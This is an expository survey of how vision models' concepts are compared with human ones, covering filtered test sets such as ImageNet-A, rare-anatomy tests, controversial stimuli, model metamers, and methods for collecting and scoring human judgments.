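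Models that score similarly on easy photographs can differ much more on hard ones. *IronViT* (2026) compared networks of similar size, whose scores ranged from 81.1% to 83.8% on ordinary ImageNet and from 79.9% to 90.2% on ImageNet-A.

### Why the filter distorts comparisons

The ResNet-50 models used to filter ImageNet-A score zero on it because Hendrycks and colleagues removed every photograph those models classified correctly. Suppose models A and B each misread 100 out of 1,000 photographs, and 40 of those errors are the same. If a tester keeps only the 100 photographs that A misreads, A scores 0% and B scores 60%. Filtering against B would reverse the scores, although both models are 90% accurate on the full collection.

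Models that resemble the filter also score lower on the filtered set, since they share more of its errors. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) measured this for language tasks with 18 pretrained models. Filtering lowered scores most for models built on the same pretrained network as the filter, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. Filtering also tended to select items on which annotators disagreed.

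The filter also keeps a disproportionate share of mislabelled photographs, for the same reason. Suppose 1% of the dragonfly photographs had the wrong label. A good classifier would disagree with nearly all of those labels, so about 814 mislabelled photographs would pass the filter and make up 9% of the 8,925 that remained. The dataset therefore depends heavily on the students' work at the end.

The filtering for ImageNet-A did not use DenseNet-121, which still scored only about 2%. Selection therefore does not fully explain the low scores, and the photographs exposed errors that many networks of the time shared. But an ImageNet-A score does not measure a model's error rate on photographs in general, and it cannot fairly rank ResNet-50 against other models because the filtering used ResNet-50.

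A fair comparison starts with photographs chosen without using any of the models being compared. ObjectNet comes close to this. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) says that crowd workers photographed its objects with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. A tester who does use a model to filter photographs should leave that model and related ones out of the ranking, or build a separate set against each model and report every model's score on every set. The tester should also report each model's accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and ask people who had no part in the selection to label the same pictures from the same list.

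### Pictures that contradict the usual answer

Vision-language models can often guess the answer to a question without using the picture. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested this by removing the pictures. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 40.2% on a test of general perception, but only from 31.5% to 24.4% on a test of professional knowledge, so most of the latter score did not depend on the pictures.

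NaturalBench (2024) is one of several tests designed to limit such guessing. According to *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025), the test's questions about pictures are easy for people and hard for models, and it penalises answers that ignore the picture.

Mayer and colleagues applied a similar idea to medical images. Their test has 100 images of rare anatomical variants, such as a hand with six fingers, two kidneys fused into one, or a heart that points to the right. Another 100 images show the usual anatomy, and each of the 34 questions is asked about both kinds. A model that always gave the textbook answer would get every usual image right and every rare one wrong. The researchers chose the images by anatomy, not by whether a model failed on them, which avoids the selection effect.

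The 25 models averaged 71% on usual anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. The human figures come from three medical students. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Viewer | Usual anatomy, correct | Rare anatomy, correct | Rare anatomy, textbook answer | Share of errors that match the textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% | 88% |
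| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 83% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.0% | 18.0% | 76.0% | 93% |

All of these models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

The last column needs careful interpretation because a question about which side the heart points to has only one wrong answer, which for a rare image is the textbook one. The students' errors also tended toward the textbook answer, although they made far fewer. Counting questions are better evidence because they allow many wrong answers. Models counted five fingers in 74% of cases with extra fingers, and two kidneys in 96% of cases where the kidneys had fused.

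### Is the concept tied to the typical case?

A model that counts five fingers on a six-fingered hand applies the concept "hand with five fingers" to a hand on which people count six. It has probably still recognised a hand, so the error doesn't show that its concept of a hand requires five fingers. The miscount resembles the invariance errors of robust digit classifiers, since the extra finger changes the human answer but not the model's.

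That mismatch also changes with the wording of the prompt. Mayer and colleagues told three models that an image was likely to show a particular rare variant, and that they should answer otherwise only on direct visual evidence. This hint was false for the usual images, and accuracy on them fell from 80% to 42% for GPT-5 and from 81% to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's accuracy on the rare images rose from 44% to 95%, but there the prompt contained the right answer. The errors fit better with models that answer from whatever they expect to see than with models that follow a fixed rule that hands have five fingers, because a false hint should not have overturned such a rule so easily.

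Expectation may not be the only cause. When the prompt mentioned that the image might show rare anatomy, seven of eight models improved, but only by 4 to 14 points. Mayer and colleagues also asked two models to draw a box around each finger, kidney or other structure. Counting Gemini 2.5 Pro's boxes gave the right number for 83.7% of usual images and 9.9% of rare ones. The model may not have detected the extra or missing parts at all. The researchers say they can't determine how much of the failure comes from vision and how much from language.

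### A different concept or an ordinary mistake?

One misread photograph could be a slip rather than evidence that the model's concept differs from the human one, which is the performance objection also made to pixel attacks. Before treating misreadings as such evidence, a tester should remove the photographs on which the model may have been right. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 ImageNet photographs from 625 categories and found that 37.9% showed objects from several categories and 4.3% showed none. One photograph labelled "sunglasses" also contains a T-shirt and a bubble, so a model that answers "T-shirt" hasn't misread it.

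With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, and the largest gain for any model was 10.8 points. Part of the gain is automatic, because the scoring counts any answer as correct for a photograph with no valid label. EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's original labels, gained nothing. On photographs where the annotators replaced the original label, EVA-02 matched the new label 26.8% of the time and GPT-4o 38.3%. EVA-02 has probably learned some of the original labellers' habits along with the categories.

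The errors that remain may have a common cause. After viewing tens of thousands of candidates for ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers associated feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and wood with nails. Those errors suggest that the classifiers' concepts include an object's usual surroundings. But classifiers also labelled photographs of a swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". These errors have no obvious common cause and look more like plain confusion.

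Looking only at errors can mislead, because snow may be just as common in the photographs that a model gets right. A better test changes the suspected cause and keeps the object. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports such a test, in which the object from one photograph is pasted onto the background of another. A classifier built on a network trained with the SigLIP method scored 96.4% on the original photographs, 89.4% when the new background came from the same category, and 78.4% when it came from a random one. Cutting and pasting therefore lowered accuracy by about 7 points, and the unsuitable background lowered it by another 11.

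A suspected cause should also predict errors that nobody has seen yet. If a model's concept of a hummingbird includes the feeder, the model should label empty feeders "hummingbird" and miss hummingbirds more often when no feeder is in the picture. A tester can collect both kinds of photograph before running the model, then check the prediction. Mayer and colleagues first proposed that models favour typical anatomy, then gathered images in which the typical answer would be wrong. The 96% result for fused kidneys supports their proposal, although the prompt experiment complicates the explanation.

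Most errors on ImageNet-A probably don't share a single cause. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of the photographs, about 6,000, and its accuracy on the rest stayed below 2%. If a few causes explained most of the errors, this training should have helped, though 6,000 photographs may be too few. Jia and colleagues found parts of CLIP that respond strongly to misleading words in a picture, but they found no consistent pattern of this kind for ImageNet-A.

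### Photographs compared with small perturbations

When a model misreads an unmodified photograph, its answer can be compared with the labels people gave that same photograph. Nobody has to choose a perturbation radius or assume that a change is invisible, which is the weakest step in the argument from small perturbations. Because the photograph came from a camera, models can also make similar errors in ordinary use.

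A perturbation attack searches for the worst case near each picture, but a collection of photographs contains only what people happened to take and find. A model could therefore classify all 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A correctly and still misclassify a new one.

Robustness to small perturbations does not carry over to unmodified photographs, or vice versa. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 1.68%, a difference of only about 37 photographs. In Jia and colleagues' audit, CLIP models made robust to small perturbations scored 34.17%, below ordinary CLIP. But Croce and colleagues showed that ordinary CLIP is easy to fool with pixel changes.

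Additional training data helps much more with photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that the robustness methods of the time barely changed scores on ImageNet-A. On several other collections of new photographs, only models trained on more data improved consistently. The later rise to 92.6% is consistent with a benefit from more data, but the newer models are also larger and differ in design.

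If a concept is a set of pictures, a model that learns to label swimming alligators correctly has moved closer to the human concept, however it learned to do so. But ImageNet-A contains photographs on which ResNet-50 disagreed with people, and a newer model may disagree with people on different ones, which would take a new search to find. The photographs also came from public websites, so a model trained on billions of web pictures may have seen some of them. And if people score about 90%, a model at 92.6% must match the dataset's label on some photographs where people do not, so further gains are a poor measure of how closely it agrees with people.

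Models may also improve on common objects without improving much on rare cases. In Mayer and colleagues' test, the smallest Qwen3-VL model scored 71.0% on usual anatomy and 25.0% on rare anatomy. The largest, which has more than 100 times as many weights, scored 78.0% and 25.9%.

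## Comparing whole categories: where models and people draw the line

A model can label every photograph in a collection correctly and still put the line between cats and dogs where people would not, because few photographs lie near that line. Pictures that could fall on either side have no dataset label and no clear original whose label they could take. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) search for such pictures without knowing the human label in advance. They look for controversial images, which two models confidently put in different categories, and then ask people what each image shows. At least one of the two models must disagree with people about each image. The search does not require a limit on the size of a change to an image, or the assumption that the change keeps the category the same.

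### Pictures that split two models

Suppose the aim is a picture that model A reads as a 7 and model B reads as a 3. Golan and colleagues score each candidate by

score = min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability, according to model A, that the picture contains a 7. Every model has a separate probability for each digit, so it can report two digits at once or none. If A gives 0.95 to "7" and 0.10 to "3", while B gives 0.80 to "3" and 0.05 to "7", the score is the smallest of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, which is 0.80. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score, and a picture needs about 0.75 to qualify. If two models divided 3s from 7s in exactly the same way, the search would find nothing.

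Golan and colleagues made controversial images, on which two models disagree, for every pair among nine models trained on MNIST. Thirty people then looked at 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present, with the option of rating all ten as absent. Images on which two ordinary classifiers disagreed mostly looked meaningless to people, which counts against both classifiers. One of these classifiers still detected digits in meaningless patterns, even though its training had included images without digits. In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Kriegeskorte told the Zuckerman Institute that such experiments usually show that all current models are wrong, though some less than others.

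The model that best predicted people's ratings of digits learns how pictures of each digit vary, then picks the digit whose variations best account for the picture. On CIFAR-10, with seven models and 60 people, the best predictor was a hybrid that learns both to classify photographs and to estimate how likely a picture is to occur. Two adversarially trained networks came next, ahead of the ordinary ones. No model reached the noise ceiling, which is the best agreement possible given how much people differ from one another.

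However, which model came closest to people depended on the pictures. On ordinary digits, the winning model predicted people's responses less well than standard classifiers did, and on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the best predictor was a conventional network first trained on ImageNet.

People also disagree with one another near the boundary between categories. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to generate images of digits that two classifiers labelled differently or that one classifier was uncertain about, and collected answers from 246 people. For roughly 80% of the images, at least four in five answers named one of the two intended digits. More than half of the images received mixed answers, but each had only about six answers, so one dissenter was enough to make them mixed. Further training on these answers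 raised the networks' accuracy in predicting people's choices by about 20 percentage points. For one network, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's rose from 0.08 to 0.74. Networks can evidently learn which images people disagree about, but ordinary training, with one label per image, teaches them little about this disagreement.

### A thousand images for four robust models

When Golan and colleagues set robust networks against each other, many of the resulting pictures were unrecognisable. Reznik and colleagues wanted pictures that people could classify, so they searched the inputs of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. Reznik and colleagues worked as follows:

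1. Choose two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and give each a different target category. The eight possible targets were four animals (a lion, a golden retriever, a tailed frog and an indigo bird) and four vehicles (a race car, a garbage truck, a container ship and a military plane).
2. Give the generator 128 random numbers and a mixture of the two categories, half and half to begin with.
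3. Generate 22 pictures from slightly different inputs. If the targets are "frog" for model A and "truck" for model B, score each picture by −log p_A(frog) − log p_B(truck), which is close to zero only when both models are confident.
4. Move the inputs towards those that scored best, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.
5. Do all this at least eight times from different starting points, and keep the three pictures on which the models disagree most confidently.

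The search produced 1,008 images across six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of categories. It uses no gradients, so the misleading gradients that defeat some attacks cannot affect it.

Sixty people each judged 168 images, which gave ten judgments per image. For each image, they chose between the two target categories, with no time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often each predictor matched an individual person's answer.

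| Predictor | Agreement with a person |
|---|---|
| The four models, on images aimed at them | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on images aimed at other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust models, on all images | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| Another person | 81.3% |
| The majority of the nine other people | 85.9% |

On the images aimed at each of the four models, a person's answer matched the majority answer of the other people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

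### Why the average had to be 50%

The four figures in the first row of the table had to average 50%. For each image, two models chose different labels and each person had to pick one of those two labels, so every answer agrees with exactly one of the two models. Four models would average 50% on this test whether they were very poor or almost never disagreed with people.

Two further results have the same problem. On images where all ten people gave the same answer, the four models scored between 45.3% and 54.5%. On answers that people called certain, the models scored between 48.0% and 52.6%. People's agreement and confidence show that the images were clear, but neither can move the models' average away from 50%.

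None of the four models is much closer to people than the others. Their scores had to average 50%, but individual scores could have differed widely. Reznik and colleagues simulated human answers as if people drew their lines where one of the models does. They used that model's predictions to set the probability of each choice, with enough randomness added to match the real disagreement between people. The chosen model scored 85.5% to 87.9%, depending on which of the four it was, which would leave the other three averaging about 38%. In the real data, the split was never more lopsided than 57.9% to 42.1%, even within single pairs of models.

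This leaves open how close they all are. Suppose the search finds every disagreement between models A and B equally easily, and count only the errors that one of them makes and the other does not:

| Pictures that only A gets wrong | Pictures that only B gets wrong | People agree with A | People agree with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 in 1,000 | 200 in 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
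| 1 in 1,000 | 9 in 1,000 | 90% | 10% |

The score depends on the ratio of the two error rates, not their size. Errors that A and B share don't affect it, because they don't make A and B disagree.

### Images aimed at other models

The way an image was made doesn't determine whether a third model, not used in making it, agrees with people. If the four models made only rare errors, each on different images, then an image that split two of them would show an error by one, and a third model would nearly always agree with people. It would score about 86%, as the majority of other people did. The actual scores were 64.6% to 72.0%, so the third model often erred too.

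The 17 additional models support the same conclusion. If a typical person agrees with the majority about 88% of the time, a model that agrees with individuals 67.3% of the time matches the majority on roughly 73% of the images. It therefore disagrees with the majority on more than a quarter of the images, most of which people didn't find hard. This estimate assumes that the model's misses are unrelated to how divided people were.

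The error rate of a quarter applies to images that Reznik and colleagues selected because they divide robust models, not to generated pictures in general. Other robust models probably find the same images difficult. The generator also began from an even mixture of two categories, so many of the pictures are probably hybrids. People might look inconsistent too on pictures found by searching for disagreement between two particular observers, but no one can yet run that search.

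Pairs of models agreed with each other on 67.2% of the images, about as often as models agreed with people. Robust models therefore don't share one machine-like way of telling frogs from trucks. If their errors differ that much, a majority vote of the 17 models might match people better than any single model does. The researchers released the models' outputs, so anyone could check this.

Across the 17 models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between robust accuracy and agreement with people, nor did they find one for ordinary accuracy or model size. They used two measures of agreement, and the six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. With only 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate one. All 17 models are also robust, with accuracies of 42% to 64% under PGD, so the result concerns differences among robust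 models. It does not show whether robust training itself improves agreement, though Golan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results on that question are encouraging.

Reznik and colleagues point out that they tested models trained for a single norm and radius, L-infinity at 4/255, and only one trained copy of each. The experiment is also limited by its eight categories, most of which look nothing alike, and by the choice between only two labels. A picture that nobody would call a frog or a truck without prompting still gets one of those labels, so the experiment compares frogs with trucks but doesn't find the point where people would say "none".

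### How far a category extends

That outer limit is what Salvatore and colleagues studied when they estimated that the pictures an ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepts vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, against about 10 for real photographs of a category. To get this figure, Salvatore and colleagues run their search from random noise up to a million times, following the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%. They then find the independent directions in which the resulting pictures vary, and write λ₁ to λ_D for the variances along them. The effective dimension, called the participation ratio, is

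d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the pictures vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d equals k. If they vary in only two directions, with variances 9 and 1, d is 100/82, or about 1.22, because a direction with little variance adds little to d.

The gap is even wider on ImageNet, where the set of images an ordinary ResNet-50 accepts has more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions and the set of photographs has about 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction also comes close to nearly every picture, which would explain why small perturbations work. In Salvatore and colleagues' simplified model, the accepted set is a filled ellipsoid of dimension d in an input space of dimension D. The directions it does not extend in add (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance from a random picture. When D is 3,072, this is about 510 for a set of 10 dimensions and 2 for a set of 3,060.

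If this explanation is right, networks with higher robust accuracy should have lower-dimensional sets, and this held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the dimension ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and samples from all ten categories were unrecognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the dimension was 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and samples from both categories looked like the animals.

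The 90% threshold may account for part of this trend. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A robust network's accepted set therefore excludes most of the photographs it classifies correctly, and the search must add much more evidence of a deer before it stops. Setting each network's threshold at its own typical confidence would remove this difference. The problem is worse for CLIP, where the researchers required a picture-caption similarity of 0.6, although real photographs reach about 0.3. Samples for "a photo of a bedroom" had about the same dimension as samples for a string of random letters.

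An earlier study suggests that lower dimension is not always better. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took a random flat slice through a photograph of another category and searched only that slice for a picture the network accepts. Two flat surfaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the space, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. CIFAR-10 images occupy a space of 3,072 dimensions, so if slices of d dimensions reliably contain an accepted picture, the accepted set has about 3,072 − d dimensions. By this estimate, every CIFAR-10 category of an ordinary network had more than 3,000. This time the search did not start from noise.

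But in Fort and colleagues' study, networks that coped better with random noise and with 15 other kinds of image damage had higher-dimensional sets, as did networks trained on more photographs. The study did not vary adversarial training, so the two trends can both be real. A network that learns to classify noisy pictures of cats as cats has to enlarge its set, and people also recognize cats in noisy pictures.

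### Do noisy photographs enlarge the human set?

People still see a cat in a photograph after faint noise is added in any direction. The set of images people call cats therefore contains a small ball around every clear photograph of a cat, and a ball in a space of 3,072 dimensions also has 3,072 dimensions. By a plain count, the human concept has as many dimensions as the network's. Fort and colleagues call plain counts brittle because moving a single point very slightly can change them. Salvatore and colleagues never measure noisy photographs, so their experiments do not answer the objection.

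Their formula gives a rough answer if we assume d is 10 and each pixel value has a variance of 0.06 across photographs of a category, which is about right for CIFAR-10. Independent noise adds its own variance to every λ. The table applies this to noise added to the photographs, and to blends of photographs with the uniform noise from which the network's samples start.

| Pictures | Effective dimension |
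|---|---|
| Photographs | 10 |
| Photographs plus noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 | 10.3 |
| Photographs plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 13.6 |
| Blends of 50% photograph and 50% noise | 56 |
| Blends of 30% photograph and 70% noise | 590 |

Faint noise hardly matters because the formula gives little weight to directions with low variance. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the variance in each of 3,072 directions, while ten equal main directions would each have a variance of about 18.

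The starting point matters much more. Sampling the human set the way Salvatore and colleagues sampled the network's would mean starting from noise and stopping at the first picture that people call a cat. Such pictures would keep much of the noise, like the blends in the last two rows. People could probably recognise many cats in an even blend, and perhaps some at 30%. The human figure would then be in the tens or hundreds, still far below 3,060, so the conclusion about ordinary networks holds. But the most robust networks average about 250, so comparing them with a human figure of 10 could greatly exaggerate how much wider their sets are than ours.

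Two sets with the same dimension can still contain different pictures. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of the networks' samples with those of real photographs. Even for the most robust networks, the overlap was barely better than chance. Robust training seems to remove many static-like pictures from a category, which lowers its dimension, without necessarily moving the boundary between frogs and trucks to where people put it. That would explain why the dimension falls as robust accuracy rises, while Reznik and colleagues found no matching rise in agreement.

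### Pictures that a model cannot tell apart

A more direct check is to generate pictures from noise and show them to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did this with model metamers, pictures that produce nearly the same activity in a network as a given photograph. (In colour science, metamers are different mixtures of light that look the same.) They start from noise and adjust the pixels until one stage of the network responds almost as it does to the photograph. Ilyas and colleagues did this with a network's last layer, but Feather, Leclerc and colleagues repeat it for stages throughout the network. Everything after the matched stage depends on it, so the network's answer stays the same too.

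People then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers from early stages, which closely resemble the original photographs. For metamers from the last stages of ten standard networks, people's accuracy was near chance, and many of the pictures looked like noise. People's answers therefore show that the network's category includes pictures they do not recognise as members. These are invariance errors like those Jacobsen and colleagues produced, with no limit on the size of the change. Results were similar for networks that learned without labels, networks trained to rely less on texture, and networks that recognise spoken words.

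Adversarial training made the metamers of every vision network that Feather and colleagues tested easier for people to recognise. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. People still recognised late-stage metamers from the adversarially trained networks less often than real photographs, and asking them to choose among 16 categories overstates how recognisable severely distorted pictures are.

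Here too, a network's robustness was a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were. Across 26 vision networks, the two correlated at 0.73, but mostly because the adversarially trained networks formed one group and the rest another. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The version that blurs its signals before discarding detail had much more recognisable metamers than the version that imitates the brain's first visual area.

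Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's metamers, and their accuracy closely tracked people's. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, which is consistent with the low agreement between models on Reznik and colleagues' images. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to other networks as well as to people, so it seems to remove some of these peculiarities.

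Passing the metamer test proves little by itself. A program that copied its input unchanged from stage to stage would have perfectly recognisable metamers but no concepts. Failing the test is more informative, unless each person also ignores some differences that other people notice. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system must have such idiosyncrasies, since changes in training and design reduced them in networks, but this is untested in people, whose metamers they could not generate.

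*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how far a photograph can change before people notice. The researchers change a photograph along a chosen direction, briefly show the original and the altered version, and ask which of the two a third picture matches. A computer uses each answer to set the size of the next change until it finds the point where people start to notice. This tests whether people can tell two pictures apart, but the researchers note that the method works with other tasks if the computer can generate pictures fast enough. With a naming task, it could measure how far a photograph of a cat can change before people stop calling it a cat. The experiment explored nine directions, all taken from an adversarially trained network, so it would miss any change that people respond to but the network does not represent.

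## Collecting the human judgments

Testers can ask people what a picture shows, whether it looks altered, or which of two pictures is closer to a third. Researchers have used all three questions to check adversarial examples, but only the first produces a human label.

### Three questions

A photo of a cat tinted green looks altered but still shows a cat, so it is fair to count a model as wrong if it calls the image a golf cart. A generator may also make mistakes that look like real photographs but show the wrong animal.

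The similarity question suits people because they find it easier to compare pictures than to put a number on the distance between them. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) uses these comparisons to attack a network. A program generates a batch of candidate pictures, a person picks those that look closest to the original, and the program generates the next batch near the chosen ones. The search needs no formula for distance, and about ten rounds of questions were enough to find a picture that the network misclassified. It also worked on networks trained to resist L-infinity changes. But the person never says what the pictures show, so the one they pick as closest to an 8 may already be a 3.

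### Which answers to offer

Letting people name a picture freely avoids suggesting answers to them and can reveal categories that the tester did not expect. But someone then has to match answers such as "kitten", "tabby" and "some sort of lynx" to the model's labels. A fixed list removes that work, but it forces people to choose an answer even when none fits. With two options, they will agree with a model on about half of a set of meaningless pictures by chance. One compromise is to ask for a free name first and then show the list.

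The list should include "none", or the tester can't tell a picture that has changed category from one that has become unreadable. People may need prompting to use it. In the first *SCOOTER* experiment, many people failed the colour-blindness test because they never chose "I don't see a digit", which was the right answer for a plate with no digit. The researchers rewrote the instructions to stress that option. Instructions for naming pictures should also say whether a drawing or a toy counts as a cat.

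Unlimited viewing time is the natural choice for comparing concepts, since a person who misreads a picture at a glance may correct the mistake a second later. Short exposures help researchers measure small influences on people's answers, because they make people err even on ordinary pictures. They also leave the brain less time for feedback between its visual areas, a process most image classifiers lack.

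### How many people, and how much agreement?

Suppose that 60% of people would call a picture a cat, and the tester accepts a label only if at least 70% of the panel agree on it. The picture should fail, but a panel of 10 will pass it 38% of the time, a panel of 30 will pass it 18% of the time, and a panel of 100 will pass it 2% of the time. Small panels are much more reliable for clear pictures. If 90% of people would say "cat", a panel of 10 reaches the threshold 99% of the time.

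How strict it is to require everyone to agree depends heavily on the size of the panel. If each person presses the wrong button on 2% of trials, 10 people will all agree on a perfectly clear picture 82% of the time, and 40 people only 45% of the time. A fixed percentage, chosen before anyone sees the data, is easier to defend. A high threshold also removes pictures near the boundary between categories, which is appropriate for finding clear errors but not for finding out where people place that boundary.

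Some participants answer carelessly. Reznik and colleagues checked for answers given in under a second, errors on five obvious photographs, inconsistent answers to repeated pictures, and runs of more than five identical answers. They set the limits in a pilot study and then applied them unchanged, which excluded 4 of 64 people. *SCOOTER* lost far more participants. Of the 128 people invited to its first experiment, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed a comprehension check and 5 failed the attention checks. After other dropouts, 74 remained. Photographs used as attention checks need to be unambiguous, because a check that removes people for unusual answers can also remove real disagreement.

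Another approach is to estimate how often people answer at random and correct for it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) mixed in trials that showed only a blue circle or triangle. If a person presses a random button on a share λ of trials, and there are k buttons, a simple model of the result is

observed share = (1 − λ) · true share + λ / k

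With nine buttons, a λ of 10% and an observed share of 55% for "cat", the true share is (0.55 − 0.011) / 0.9, or about 60%.

### Working out a noise ceiling

A tester should judge a model's agreement with people against the noise ceiling, and can estimate that ceiling from the same answers. In this invented example, ten people label five pictures cat (C) or dog (D).

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
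|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| B | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | D |
| C | D | D | D | C | D | D | D | D | D | C |
| D | D | C | D | D | C | C | D | C | D | D |
| E | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D |

We score person 1 by comparing their answers with the majority answers of the other nine people. The majority chose "cat" for A and B and "dog" for C and D, as did person 1. On E, five of the nine chose "dog" and four chose "cat", but person 1 chose "cat", so person 1 scores 4 out of 5. Scoring all ten people this way gives 4, 3, 4, 3, 3, 3, 4, 3, 4 and 2, a total of 33 matches out of 50, or 66%.

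The 66% figure is too low to be a ceiling, because of picture E. Removing any person from an even split leaves a 5–4 majority against that person, so E scores 0 out of 10, although a model that always said "cat" would match five people. A model that gave the majority answer of all ten people on each picture would match 10 + 9 + 8 + 6 + 5 = 38 of the 50 answers, or 76%, which is an upper bound. The true ceiling is between 66% and 76%. Without picture E, both calculations give 82.5%.

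A model that gets only picture D wrong matches 36 of the 50 answers, or 72%. This is above the lower bound, but it doesn't mean the model is more human than people are. A model that gets only picture A wrong matches 28, or 56%. Both models make one error, but the second should score lower because nobody had any doubt about picture A.

### Pictures that fail to look unaltered

Many papers on unrestricted attacks describe their pictures as imperceptibly altered. *SCOOTER* tested that description on six attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. Its definition starts from a photograph with one correct label, which the model gets right, and a transformation that no Lp limit defines. The changed picture is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

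1. The most common human label is the same for both pictures.
2. The model gives the changed picture a different label.
3. People's average rating of how altered the changed picture looks is within a tolerance Δ of their average for original photographs.

To measure the third condition, the experiments had 346 people each rate 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). All the altered photographs had fooled a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L-infinity changes of 4/255.

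The researchers used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference between two averages with an ordinary significance test does not show that they are equal. An equivalence test initially assumes that the averages differ by more than a chosen margin, and an attack passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in both directions. They set the margin at 0.2, based on how much the average for real photographs varied between simulated groups of 50 raters.

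| Attack | Fooled the model | Altered, average | Real, average | Altered pictures that GPT-4o detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89.1% |
| Recolouring from hints (cAdv) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61.4% |

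All six attacks failed. Even for AdvPP, the subtlest, the gap between altered and real pictures was 1.11 points, more than five times the margin. A seventh study tested an attack designed to fool unseen models. Its pictures averaged −0.52, compared with 0.49 for real ones, and it fooled the target only 3.6% of the time.

People's ratings of a picture depend on the other pictures they see. Real photographs averaged around 0.9 to 1.0 in four of the studies but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP's pictures, apparently because subtle alterations made people suspicious of all the pictures. The wording and the setting matter too. In Bhattad and colleagues' own study of cAdv, people who had only a few seconds to look could hardly tell its pictures from real ones. *SCOOTER* first told participants that odd colours are a sign of editing, and attacking its robust target model may have required stronger colours.

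The first condition is essential for comparing concepts and the third is irrelevant, but nobody asked these participants what the pictures showed. Natural Color Fool, whose pictures people found the most obviously altered, fooled the model on about 2,735 of 2,966 photographs, while AdvPP fooled it on 241. If people can still name the objects in most of Natural Color Fool's pictures, those pictures provide far more evidence of a mismatch than AdvPP's. ACA's pictures most need this check because they are new images that only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object in an abstract form.

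### Can a model replace the raters?

A *SCOOTER* study costs about £215 per attack. Having GPT-4o rate every picture would cost at most about $5, so the researchers gave it the same instructions and scale as the human raters. GPT-4o judged 95.8% of real photographs correctly and detected most of the altered pictures from four attacks, but only 29.5% of those from AdvPP.

Part of that failure comes from GPT-4o's threshold between "modified" and "real". It gave AdvPP's pictures an average of 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, and real photographs 1.81. The gap of 1.31 is slightly larger than the human one, so its ratings do reflect the subtle alterations. A tester who uses a model this way should compare its ratings of altered and real pictures and ignore the zero point. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may do better.

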